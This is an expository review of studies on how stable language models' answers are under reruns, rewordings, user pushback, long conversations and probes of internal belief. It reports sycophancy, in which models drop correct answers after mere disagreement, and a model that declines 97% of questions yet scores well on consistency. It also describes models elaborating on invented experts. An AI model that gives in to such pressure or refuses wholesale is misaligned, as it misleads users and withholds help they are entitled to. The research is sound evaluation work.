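Faghih and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in October, for four older models on samples of 102 to 150 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each model answered seven wordings of each question five times at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, the correctness of Qwen 3 8B's answers differed between reruns of the same wording in 6.6% of cases and between wordings in 17.2%, so more than a third of the apparent effect of wording was noise. The remaining 10.6 points are still substantial. A difference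 of that size would arise if the model were always right under one wording and always wrong under the other for about one pair of wordings in ten.

Results differed more often between wordings than between reruns in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model was right only about 1% of the time, so there were few correct answers for a new wording to change. With deterministic decoding, results differed between reruns in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases and between wordings in up to 16.4%. So wording matters beyond rerun noise, at least for these models. For a mismatch rate of 3%, like GPT-4.1's on GSM8K, it is much less clear how much comes from the wording rather than rerun noise.

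In July, Faghih and colleagues argued that a correct answer to even one paraphrase shows that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably, since a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer can be anything. This is plausible for an obscure name, but less so for a TruthfulQA question with only a few likely answers. More importantly, repeating the same wording can also produce an occasional success, so only the difference from that baseline is due to rewording. In the October experiment, using five wordings instead of five runs of one wording raised the share of questions with at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the share with five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

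A model whose answers rarely change when a prompt is rerun may still be sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from a fixed set of experimental results. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even though each gave very stable selections when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference in selections may have been justified.

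### How much of the sensitivity comes from the grader?

Many earlier reports of prompt sensitivity were about benchmark scores, which depend on a program identifying the model's answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these programs caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark. The templates changed the instructions and answer format but not the question itself.

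A common program for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options as continuations of the prompt, instead of using the text the model would write. One of the templates asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A bare letter or the text of an option is then an unlikely continuation, so the comparison may be a poor measure of which option the model would choose. Programs that match words give "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

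On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable scores. Large swings in benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that a model is unstable unless the grading can handle different answer formats.

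However, Hua and colleagues also conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether individual answers are correct, which their own data don't support. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, a share Hua and colleagues regard as high. But the other 27% of questions got both right and wrong answers. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average accuracy had hardly changed. This is the same pattern as in the ten-question example, and the two groups disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest.

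Crude answer matching probably doesn't explain the factual results of Faghih and colleagues either. They had four models judge each answer and accepted a label only when at least three agreed. But both groups used deterministic decoding in their main experiments, so neither experiment separates the effect of wording from rerun noise.

### Consistently wrong

As with agents, a model can get a good consistency score for wordings without being any good at the task. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measures consistency on multiple-choice questions with a score called XParaCon. Each question comes in three wordings, and the model answers each wording eight times with the options in a different order. This gives three accuracies per question. With s_i for the standard deviation of the three accuracies on question i, and n for the number of questions,

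XParaCon = −log₂( (1/n) Σ_i s_i )

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point halves the average standard deviation. A model that is wrong every time gets the best possible score, because its standard deviation is zero on every question. Mistral 7B scored 2.66 on general knowledge, where it was right 70% of the time, and 2.73 on mathematics, where it was right 34% of the time. A program that picked one of five options at random would score around 3, because over eight tries its accuracy would vary by only about 14 percentage points from one wording to another. Choi's training for consistency raised the mathematics score of Llama 3.1 8B while the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 69%.

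The scores also don't apply to ordinary questions. To make the test harder, Choi kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered inconsistently, which puts that model in particular at a disadvantage.

The mismatch rate shares the first weakness. Qwen 2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of only 1.8% on SimpleQA, far better than GPT-4.1's 14%, because it declined to answer 97% of the questions.

The spread of accuracy also can't distinguish a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) attributes this point to the developers of POSIX, a sensitivity index. Faghih and colleagues compared both the answers and their correctness. On MATH-500, Llama 3 8B's answers to two wordings of a question differed in correctness 11% of the time, but the answers themselves differed 45% of the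 time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3% and 5%. Any test of whether a judgement is stable should therefore compare the answers, not just their correctness.

### Newer models

There is less evidence on newer models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to a minimum. It applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell under the worst variant of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B is included here for comparison.

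| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos clearly still hurt the stronger models. The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points, but many individual answers could have changed in both directions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues suggest may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. On the other hand, taking the worst of several variants exaggerates the drop, because when scores are noisy, the lowest of several will tend to be below the original even if the changes have no effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once,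 so, as they acknowledge, their estimate of variation due to prompts is an upper bound.

The October follow-up by Faghih and colleagues includes one 2026 model, GPT-5.4-Mini, on a benchmark of calls to software tools. Its average accuracy across wordings nearly matched that of the much smaller Qwen 3 1.7B. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5, so it succeeded on fewer tasks but did so more dependably.

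Letting a model reason at length before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the July paper, Qwen 3 32B got 44% of TruthfulQA questions right in every wording without reasoning and 70% with it, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions. In October, the same group found that reasoning lowered that share by 10.9 points on average for Qwen 3 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3.0 points.

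### Would people do any better?

People's answers also depend on wording, as survey researchers have documented for decades. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws this parallel after an experiment in which restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The parallel doesn't show whether people would have shifted more or less on the same task.

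Neither Faghih and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues asked people to answer the reworded questions. Their annotators judged whether two questions meant the same, or whether an answer was correct. A human baseline would be hard to get, because someone who has just answered a question will recognise the paraphrase and may repeat the answer from memory, which a model in a new session can't do. Researchers could give different wordings to different people, as survey researchers often do, but this measures only the shift in the average answer. To find out how often individuals change their answers, they would have to ask the same people again after a few weeks, giving some a paraphrase and others the original wording to measure how often answers change without rewording.

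## Does the answer hold up when the conversation pushes against it?

When a researcher reruns or rewords a question, the fewer times the model changes its answer, the better, because nothing relevant has changed. But a user who disagrees may have spotted a real mistake, and then the model should change its answer. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the model fails to correct its mistakes. The opposite fault is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is a kind of instability, because the model changes its answer in response to the user's displeasure, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

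Measuring this takes two rates. The unwarranted change rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons after bare disagreement, such as "I don't think that's right". The warranted change rate is the share of wrong answers that it fixes after a sound correction. Suppose four imaginary models each face 100 bare disagreements and 100 sound corrections:

| Model | Unwarranted change | Warranted change | Overall flip rate |
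|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Compliant | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Perverse | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The perverse model changes its answer after complaints and keeps it after corrections, yet its overall flip rate is the same as the careful model's. Subtracting the flip rate after complaints from the flip rate after corrections gives 90 points for the careful model and −90 for the perverse one. But the stubborn and compliant models both get 0, so a report should give both rates. As with rewordings, each rate also needs a baseline, here the flip rate when the user merely asks again.

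### How much should an objection count?

Disagreement without an argument can still be evidence if it comes from someone who is usually right. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, accounted for this by stating how reliable the objector was. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a third condition, they withheld the other model's answer. They had invented the other model, so they could make it agree or disagree at will.

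If a model has confidence p in its first answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees, its new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / ( p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a )

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this comes to 0.63, so the model should keep its answer but with less confidence. The result falls below one half exactly when p is less than a, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

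Gemma 3 switched answers much too readily when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer from it. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, but the model switched more often than not unless its confidence was at least 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold was 0.92 and 0.96, when it should have been 0.6 and 0.7. On average, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

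In an ordinary chat, however, the model's first answer is in the transcript. Showing it reduced switching after opposing advice from 85% to 39%, and raised the model's confidence even when the adviser's answer was withheld. After correcting for this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2. Overall, it remained slightly overconfident in its first answer, by about 0.09, because its bias toward that answer and its overreaction to criticism roughly cancelled out. A flip rate close to the ideal can therefore hide two large errors, which might not cancel under different conditions. GPT-4o showed both biases too, but all the models in this experiment are now old.

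### Current models under pressure

In the best-known early result, recounted in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. Accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), so the flips did more harm than good, which the flip rate alone couldn't have shown. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also notes that each existing benchmark fixes the content of the objection, including whether the user names an alternative answer.

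Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They showed each model a question and its earlier answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. In the control, they removed only the user's line. The control was needed because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on arithmetic questions even when the user had not objected.

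In the main test, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. Some of the user's lines stated the opposite view, and others only disputed the answer. For four of the models, the table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the share of changed answers.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
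|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked similarly across different wordings of the opposite view (average rank correlation 0.82) and across different wordings of the dispute (0.88). But the correlation between the opposite-view rankings and the dispute rankings was −0.01. So it makes little sense to ask which model is the most sycophantic without specifying what the user says.

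Pressure also has much more effect on close calls. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about each story 21 times. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where at least four answers went against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. On ten of these split stories, Sonnet 5's rate of changed answers rose by 92 points. Deferring to the user on a close call may be fairly harmless, but Sonnet 5's rate also rose by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same answer all 21 times. Opus 5's rate didn't change on either kind of story.

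The stories have no agreed answers, so these changes can't be sorted into improvements and mistakes, but changes on the arithmetic questions can. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written working. When Huang and Zhang inserted a written derivation into the earlier answer, it could keep a model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one.

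Real users may push back for more than one line. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a language model play a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies. A judge model applied two rules to the eight current models they tested. The first is that a model should keep a supported position if the user merely insists, and the second is that it should revise the position if the user brings new facts or reasons. The models never broke the second rule, but they broke the first in 33% of 390 conversations on average, with a range from 14% to 46%.

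These results suggest that current models fall between careful and compliant, but the perfect record is little evidence of how they would handle harder cases, such as a valid correction in a rude or muddled message. Pulipaka and colleagues treat that record mainly as confirmation that their judge doesn't mistake justified revisions for sycophancy. The 33% probably overstates the problem in everyday use, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. That model was also one of the eight tested, so it was at a disadvantage, much like Llama 3.1 8B in Choi's paraphrase experiment.

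A system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy cut the 33% to 5%, so unwarranted change depends partly on the instructions a model is given. The models still never broke the revision rule, so there was no sign that they had become stubborn. However, the prompt did make them colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A prompt that also asked for warmth avoided this and still cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

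### Drift over a long conversation

A model's answers can also change without a user pushing for it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a verdict, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own web research, it changed only 1.7% of its answers.

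These figures don't show how much of the change was unwarranted, because the questions have no answer key and a debate may contain good arguments. The main results also lack a rerun baseline. This is a particular problem for the safety questions, because Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and another refused, and many of these were probably close calls.

One follow-up does suggest that arguments weren't the main cause. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question and had the models read the rest. Grok 4 had shifted on 90% of questions after reading the full conservative texts, and still shifted on 83% to 90% after reading the censored ones. The general slant of a text seems to have been enough to cause the shifts. However, software chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could have missed arguments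 that bear on a question indirectly.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests whether a model changes its answer when the change is warranted. The user supplies the details of a task one message at a time and doesn't argue. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the user mentions the melting, a model may answer three hours. Afterwards, it has to drop that answer and work out that Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.

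The 15 models performed 39% worse on average when they got the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got the original in one message. Putting the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the drop came from the conversation, not from how Laban and Hayashi had split up the task. They found that models tend to propose full solutions too early and then rely on them too heavily.

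To separate ability from unreliability, they ran every conversation ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. With P₉₀ and P₁₀ for the 90th and 10th percentiles of a question's scores,

aptitude = P₉₀

unreliability = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models kept most of their ability but became much less reliable. But both measures are very coarse on four of the six tasks, where a run is simply right or wrong. By the usual way of calculating percentiles, any question with at least two successes in ten runs gets an aptitude of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to three keeps its full aptitude, and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. The result therefore means that the models could still solve most of the problems some of the time.

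Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came at once, but left it at around 30 in the split conversations, even with the simulated user at temperature zero too. Restating all the details in a last message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, still short of the 93 it got with the original instruction. A user whose chat has gone wrong is probably better off starting a new session and putting everything into the first message. The models tested were leading ones in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

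### When drift is a sign of error

The two rates require someone to decide in advance whether a message deserves to change the answer. A test can avoid this by using the principle from probability theory that a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and is about to check a forecast, which has a 75% chance of raising this belief to 90% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 10%. The expected belief after checking is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, the same as before. If the person expected the forecast to raise their belief on average, they should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A model whose beliefs drift in a predictable direction violates this principle.

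He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure. Another model, usually GPT-4o, reads a model's reasoning and estimates the belief it expresses, from 0 to 1, at different points. With b for the earlier belief and Δb for the change that follows, they fit a line across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + M·b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.1, the gap between a belief of 0.9 and a belief of 0.1 grows from 0.80 to 0.88. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

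They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts on three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for opinions from a debating forum. Each figure is the drift per step of reasoning, so the drift can add up.

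A positive score could mean that the model's reasoning pushes it too far towards its first opinion, or that its first stated confidence was too low. If things that a model initially rates as 60% likely happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise the 60%, and M will be positive. The forecasting results favour the first explanation, because the set-ups with more drift also had less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, which is too strong for a correlation across set-ups, and they didn't find the link for the conference papers.

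The score would also need care as a test of user pressure. The stubborn model in the first table gets an almost perfect score because its Δb is nearly always zero. The principle also holds only if nobody has rigged the evidence. If an experimenter objects to every answer, right or wrong, even an ideal reasoner who takes the objections as honest will lose confidence on average. In a fair test, the experimenter would object to wrong answers more often than right ones, at known rates such as 70% and 30%. He and colleagues studied only drift within a model's own reasoning and left outside evidence to future work.

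### Slipping in a false claim

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, puts models under a less obvious kind of pressure. The model receives a short text about a concept such as natural selection, cut off at one of five points. GPT-5.1, acting as interviewer, asks for the main idea, then an example, then a detail that can be checked. Its fourth message brings in an invented expert or fact, and the fifth follows up to see how far the model will elaborate on it. Three judge models rate the accuracy and coherence of each reply from 0 to 1. Baxi ran this with nine models and eight concepts, and combined the ratings into an index:

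index = H × R / (F + 1 − S)

H is the largest share of the text that Baxi could remove while accuracy stayed at 0.70 or above, and R is the average coherence across the five cuts. F is the average accuracy of replies with low coherence, and S is the average coherence of replies with at least minimal accuracy.

F is in the denominator, so a model gets a lower index for being more accurate. GPT-5's index is 1.000 × 0.690 / (0.982 + 0.310) = 0.534. If its F had been 0.5 instead of 0.982 and nothing else changed, its index would have been 0.85. Baxi also reports a correlation of −0.817 between accuracy on the invented claim and the index, and concludes that rejecting fabrications strongly predicts robustness. But a negative correlation means that models which handled the invented claim better tended to rank lower. Baxi also defines "brittle" as an index of 0.30 or less, but applies the label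 to four models with scores between 0.47 and 0.55. Because of these problems, the ranking isn't a sound basis for choosing a model.

Nine models are also too few to support Baxi's general claim that robustness is unrelated to a model's size. The correlation was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The 1,800 rated replies make each model's score more precise, but they don't increase the number of models being compared. The results therefore describe only how those nine models behaved on those eight concepts, and Baxi admits later in the paper that the sample can reveal only large effects.

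The trap is a good idea, although a model that accepts an invented expert may just be playing along with the interviewer. The trap would be more informative if some of the unfamiliar claims were true, because a model that rejected every claim it didn't recognise would currently pass.

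## Can the stability of a model's belief be measured, and not just its answers?

Tests that rerun a question, reword it or argue with the model all change the input and record the answer. But a model can keep giving the same answer for reasons that have little to do with what it treats as true, such as copying its earlier reply from the transcript or following an instruction not to change its answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the belief behind the answer, which first requires defining what would count as a language model's belief.

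### Four standards for a belief

Researchers can infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in its internal activations instead. They propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

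| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth on questions the model should be able to answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It agrees across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | The reading works for cities and fails for numbers |
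| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Altering the state makes no difference to the answers |

Each standard is a matter of degree. The accuracy standard applies only to easy questions, so it still leaves room for false beliefs. Similarly, a linguist studying an unknown language first assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later works out where the speaker is mistaken.

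### Reading activations with a probe

Every layer of the network, and not only the last, produces a hidden state for each token. These are the activations that a probe reads. A simple probe takes the hidden state h of the last token, multiplies it by a list of weights w just as the model does to get a logit, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

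The researcher collects activations for many statements known to be true or false and adjusts w and b until the probe sorts them well. The language model doesn't change, and the probe receives only the activations, not the text. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones.

This information may not be about truth, because researchers can train a probe only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that probes can fail badly. They took probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly" and tested them on negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes got some training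 on other negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity. In some cases, the direction in the activations that marks truth differs between positive and negated statements about cities.

Even if a probe detects the right property, that doesn't show that the model uses it. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked the small model Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical. A probe on the best layer separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.79. The model's own answers, grouped the same way, reached only 0.67, so some of the information in the activations was probably not reflected in the answers. The study is very small, and as Lee acknowledges, every coherent statement was a control written to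 accompany an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected that difference in how the statements were written.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. For example, they can shift the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the side the probe classifies as false, then check whether the model labels the statement false. Marks and Tegmark did this for simple true-or-false questions. Broader tests are much harder, because nobody knows in enough detail how a given belief should affect what a model does.

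### Leitgeb's stability theory

Herrmann and Levinstein mostly leave stability over time to later work. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to persist as new information comes up within a conversation, and cite the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, whose theory defines belief partly by its stability.

Leitgeb builds on a simpler view, the Lockean thesis, on which believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold. This view can make a person's beliefs inconsistent. In a raffle with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% chance of losing. With a threshold of 80%, a person would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win.

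Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds a requirement. If a person believes A, its probability has to stay above the threshold t under every supposition x that they don't reject:

P(A | x) > t for every x the person does not reject

Suppose someone believes that ticket 1 will lose a fair lottery with ten tickets, and has no opinion about the other tickets. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 90%, but it drops to 50% on the supposition that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, which the person can't rule out. A detective believes that the gardener is guilty, and gives this a probability of 90%, with 6% for the cook and 4% for the driver. On the supposition that the gardener or the cook did it, the gardener's probability rises to 0.90/0.96, or 94%, and no supposition compatible with the detective's belief lowers it below 90%. If a belief is stable only when its probability stays above a threshold of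 60% on every compatible supposition, the detective's belief is stable and the belief about ticket 1 is not.

The suppositions have to be compatible with everything the person believes, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses. Otherwise, supposing "it was the cook" would overturn the detective's belief at once. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) lists several of Leitgeb's arguments for requiring stability, including that it turns probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs with as little error as possible. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) denies that rational belief should be stable in this way. It also points out that, despite its name, the theory only constrains a person's probabilities at a single time, so the detective could satisfy it today and drop the belief tomorrow for no reason.

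### Turning the theory into a score

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt Leitgeb's theory to language models. Under Leitgeb's definition, a belief that fails under one supposition is as unstable as one that fails under hundreds. They instead measure the share of suppositions that a belief survives.

They use statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some are true ("The city of Surat is located in India"), some are false, and others involve invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), so a model should suspend judgement about them. A probe reads the activations for each statement and gives probabilities for true, false and neither, which add up to 1. The statement counts as believed, rejected or suspended depending on which is highest. The threshold t is the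 lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as believed.

Next, they pair each belief P with every other statement x that the model doesn't reject, and feed the model the sentence "Given x, P." A second probe, trained on sentences of this form, reads the probability of "true" from the activations. This serves as the estimate of Pr(P | x). The graded belief stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

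Suppose two beliefs both have a probability of 0.85 on their own, the threshold is 0.40, and there are ten other statements that the model doesn't reject:

| | Estimated Pr(P \| x) for each of the ten statements | Above 0.40 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A | 0.83, 0.81, 0.76, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Belief B | 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.51, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37, 0.30, 0.22 | 5 | 0.5 |

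Belief A is more stable, although the model supports each belief equally on its own. But this difference depends on the threshold for counting a statement as believed. If the probe had counted one more borderline statement, with a probability of 0.36, both beliefs would score 0.8.

The threshold can also be very low, because the highest of three probabilities that add up to 1 can be as low as a third. With a threshold of 0.36, a belief "survives" a supposition even if the probe gives 0.38 to true and 0.52 to neither, which we would not ordinarily call still believing something.

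### What does the score pick up?

Dies and colleagues motivate the measure by comparing two models that believe Oslo is in Norway. The belief is less secure in a model that finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible than in one that rules it out. But nearly all the pairs in their data are probably about different cities, drugs or words. An ideal reasoner deciding whether Surat is in India would ignore a supposition about Norminsk, because Surat's location doesn't depend on it.

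The second probe didn't learn about relevance either. Dies and colleagues labelled its training sentences with a rule from logic. If x is false, "Given x, P" counts as neither true nor false, and otherwise it has the same truth value as P. "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" counts as true, and so does any other pairing of two true statements. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would give every true belief the same score, which would be below 1 only because of false statements the model had failed to reject.

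When one true belief scores lower than another, the most likely reason is that the statements placed before it made it harder for the probe to classify it as true. This may reflect a property of the model, such as how easily unrelated text disturbs its representation of a fact, or an error in the probe. Either way, the score is closer to a measure of distractibility than of the stability Leitgeb had in mind.

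### Twelve models in three domains

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. The table gives medians across the models, except in the row that gives a number of models.

| | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability of a model's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability predicted from belief probability (R²) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
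| Correlation between models in what remains | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Distance from probabilistic coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Extra movement per challenge, in percentage points | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The second row helps show whether γ is just belief probability in another form. Dies and colleagues fitted a flexible curve relating belief probability to γ on four fifths of the beliefs, then used it to predict γ for the rest. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The curve explained less than half of the variation in γ in every domain, so γ reflects something besides belief probability, though that might only be measurement noise.

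They checked this by comparing models. In 99.0% of pairwise comparisons, beliefs that were more fragile than their probability suggested in one model tended to be so in the other. The correlations are weak but unlikely to be pure noise. However, the correlations don't show that the models organise their beliefs in similar ways. As Dies and colleagues caution, all the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of probe, so an awkward statement could have looked fragile in every model for reasons unrelated to its connections with other beliefs.

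The difference between domains is what one would expect, since facts about cities are more clear-cut than word definitions. But the size of the scores depends heavily on the method. When Dies and colleagues used sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from the result, the scores clustered near 1, though the two methods still ranked beliefs similarly. They found no consistent relationship between stability and model size.

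### How coherent are the probabilities?

A score built from probabilities means little if the probabilities contradict each other. Dies and colleagues therefore tested whether the three probabilities for P, the three for x and the three for "Given x, P" could all come from one underlying distribution. Under the logic they use, this requires four inequalities, one of which is

Pr(P | x) ≤ Pr(P)

Their estimate can't exceed the probability that P is true, because it works more like the probability that P is true and x is not false. They warn against reading it as a standard conditional probability, which can go up as well as down. Dark clouds, for example, make rain more likely. The inequality means that in a perfectly coherent model, the belief whose probability sets the threshold would have a stability of exactly zero, because no supposition could raise it above its own probability. Some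 of the relationship between stability and belief probability is therefore built into the definition.

In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four inequalities. The fourth row of the table shows how far the typical pair was from satisfying them, as a root-mean-square adjustment to the nine probabilities. Dies and colleagues describe the adjustments as modest. This seems right for cities, but less so for word definitions, where 0.062 is equivalent to changing two of the nine probabilities by 13 percentage points each and leaving the others unchanged. In the worked example, a 4-point change in the threshold raised one belief's score from 0.5 to 0.8. Dies and colleagues recognise this problem and don't treat a small distance as proof that the stability scores are robust.

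### Does it predict what a model does under pressure?

The most useful test compares γ with behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of nearly equal probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true. They then challenged its answer three times without giving new evidence, using messages such as "Are you sure about that?" After each message, they measured the probability the model gave to its original answer. If this probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.92, then 0.85, the movement would be the average of the three changes (0.05, 0.02 and 0.07), or about 0.047.

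The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. If the combinations were independent and either group of beliefs were equally likely to move more, a count of 30 or higher would occur about once in 29,000 tries. The combinations aren't independent, since all 12 models judged statements from the same test set and several models belong to the same family, but the consistency is still notable. The models received the same messages in the same order for both statements in a pair, so the comparison needs no separate baseline for the effect of being asked again.

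The effect is small, though, at 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The measure also counts movement in both directions, so a model that becomes more confident in its answer after each objection would seem unstable. The results support a weak link between γ and fluctuation under pressure, but provide little evidence about whether a model will change its answer.

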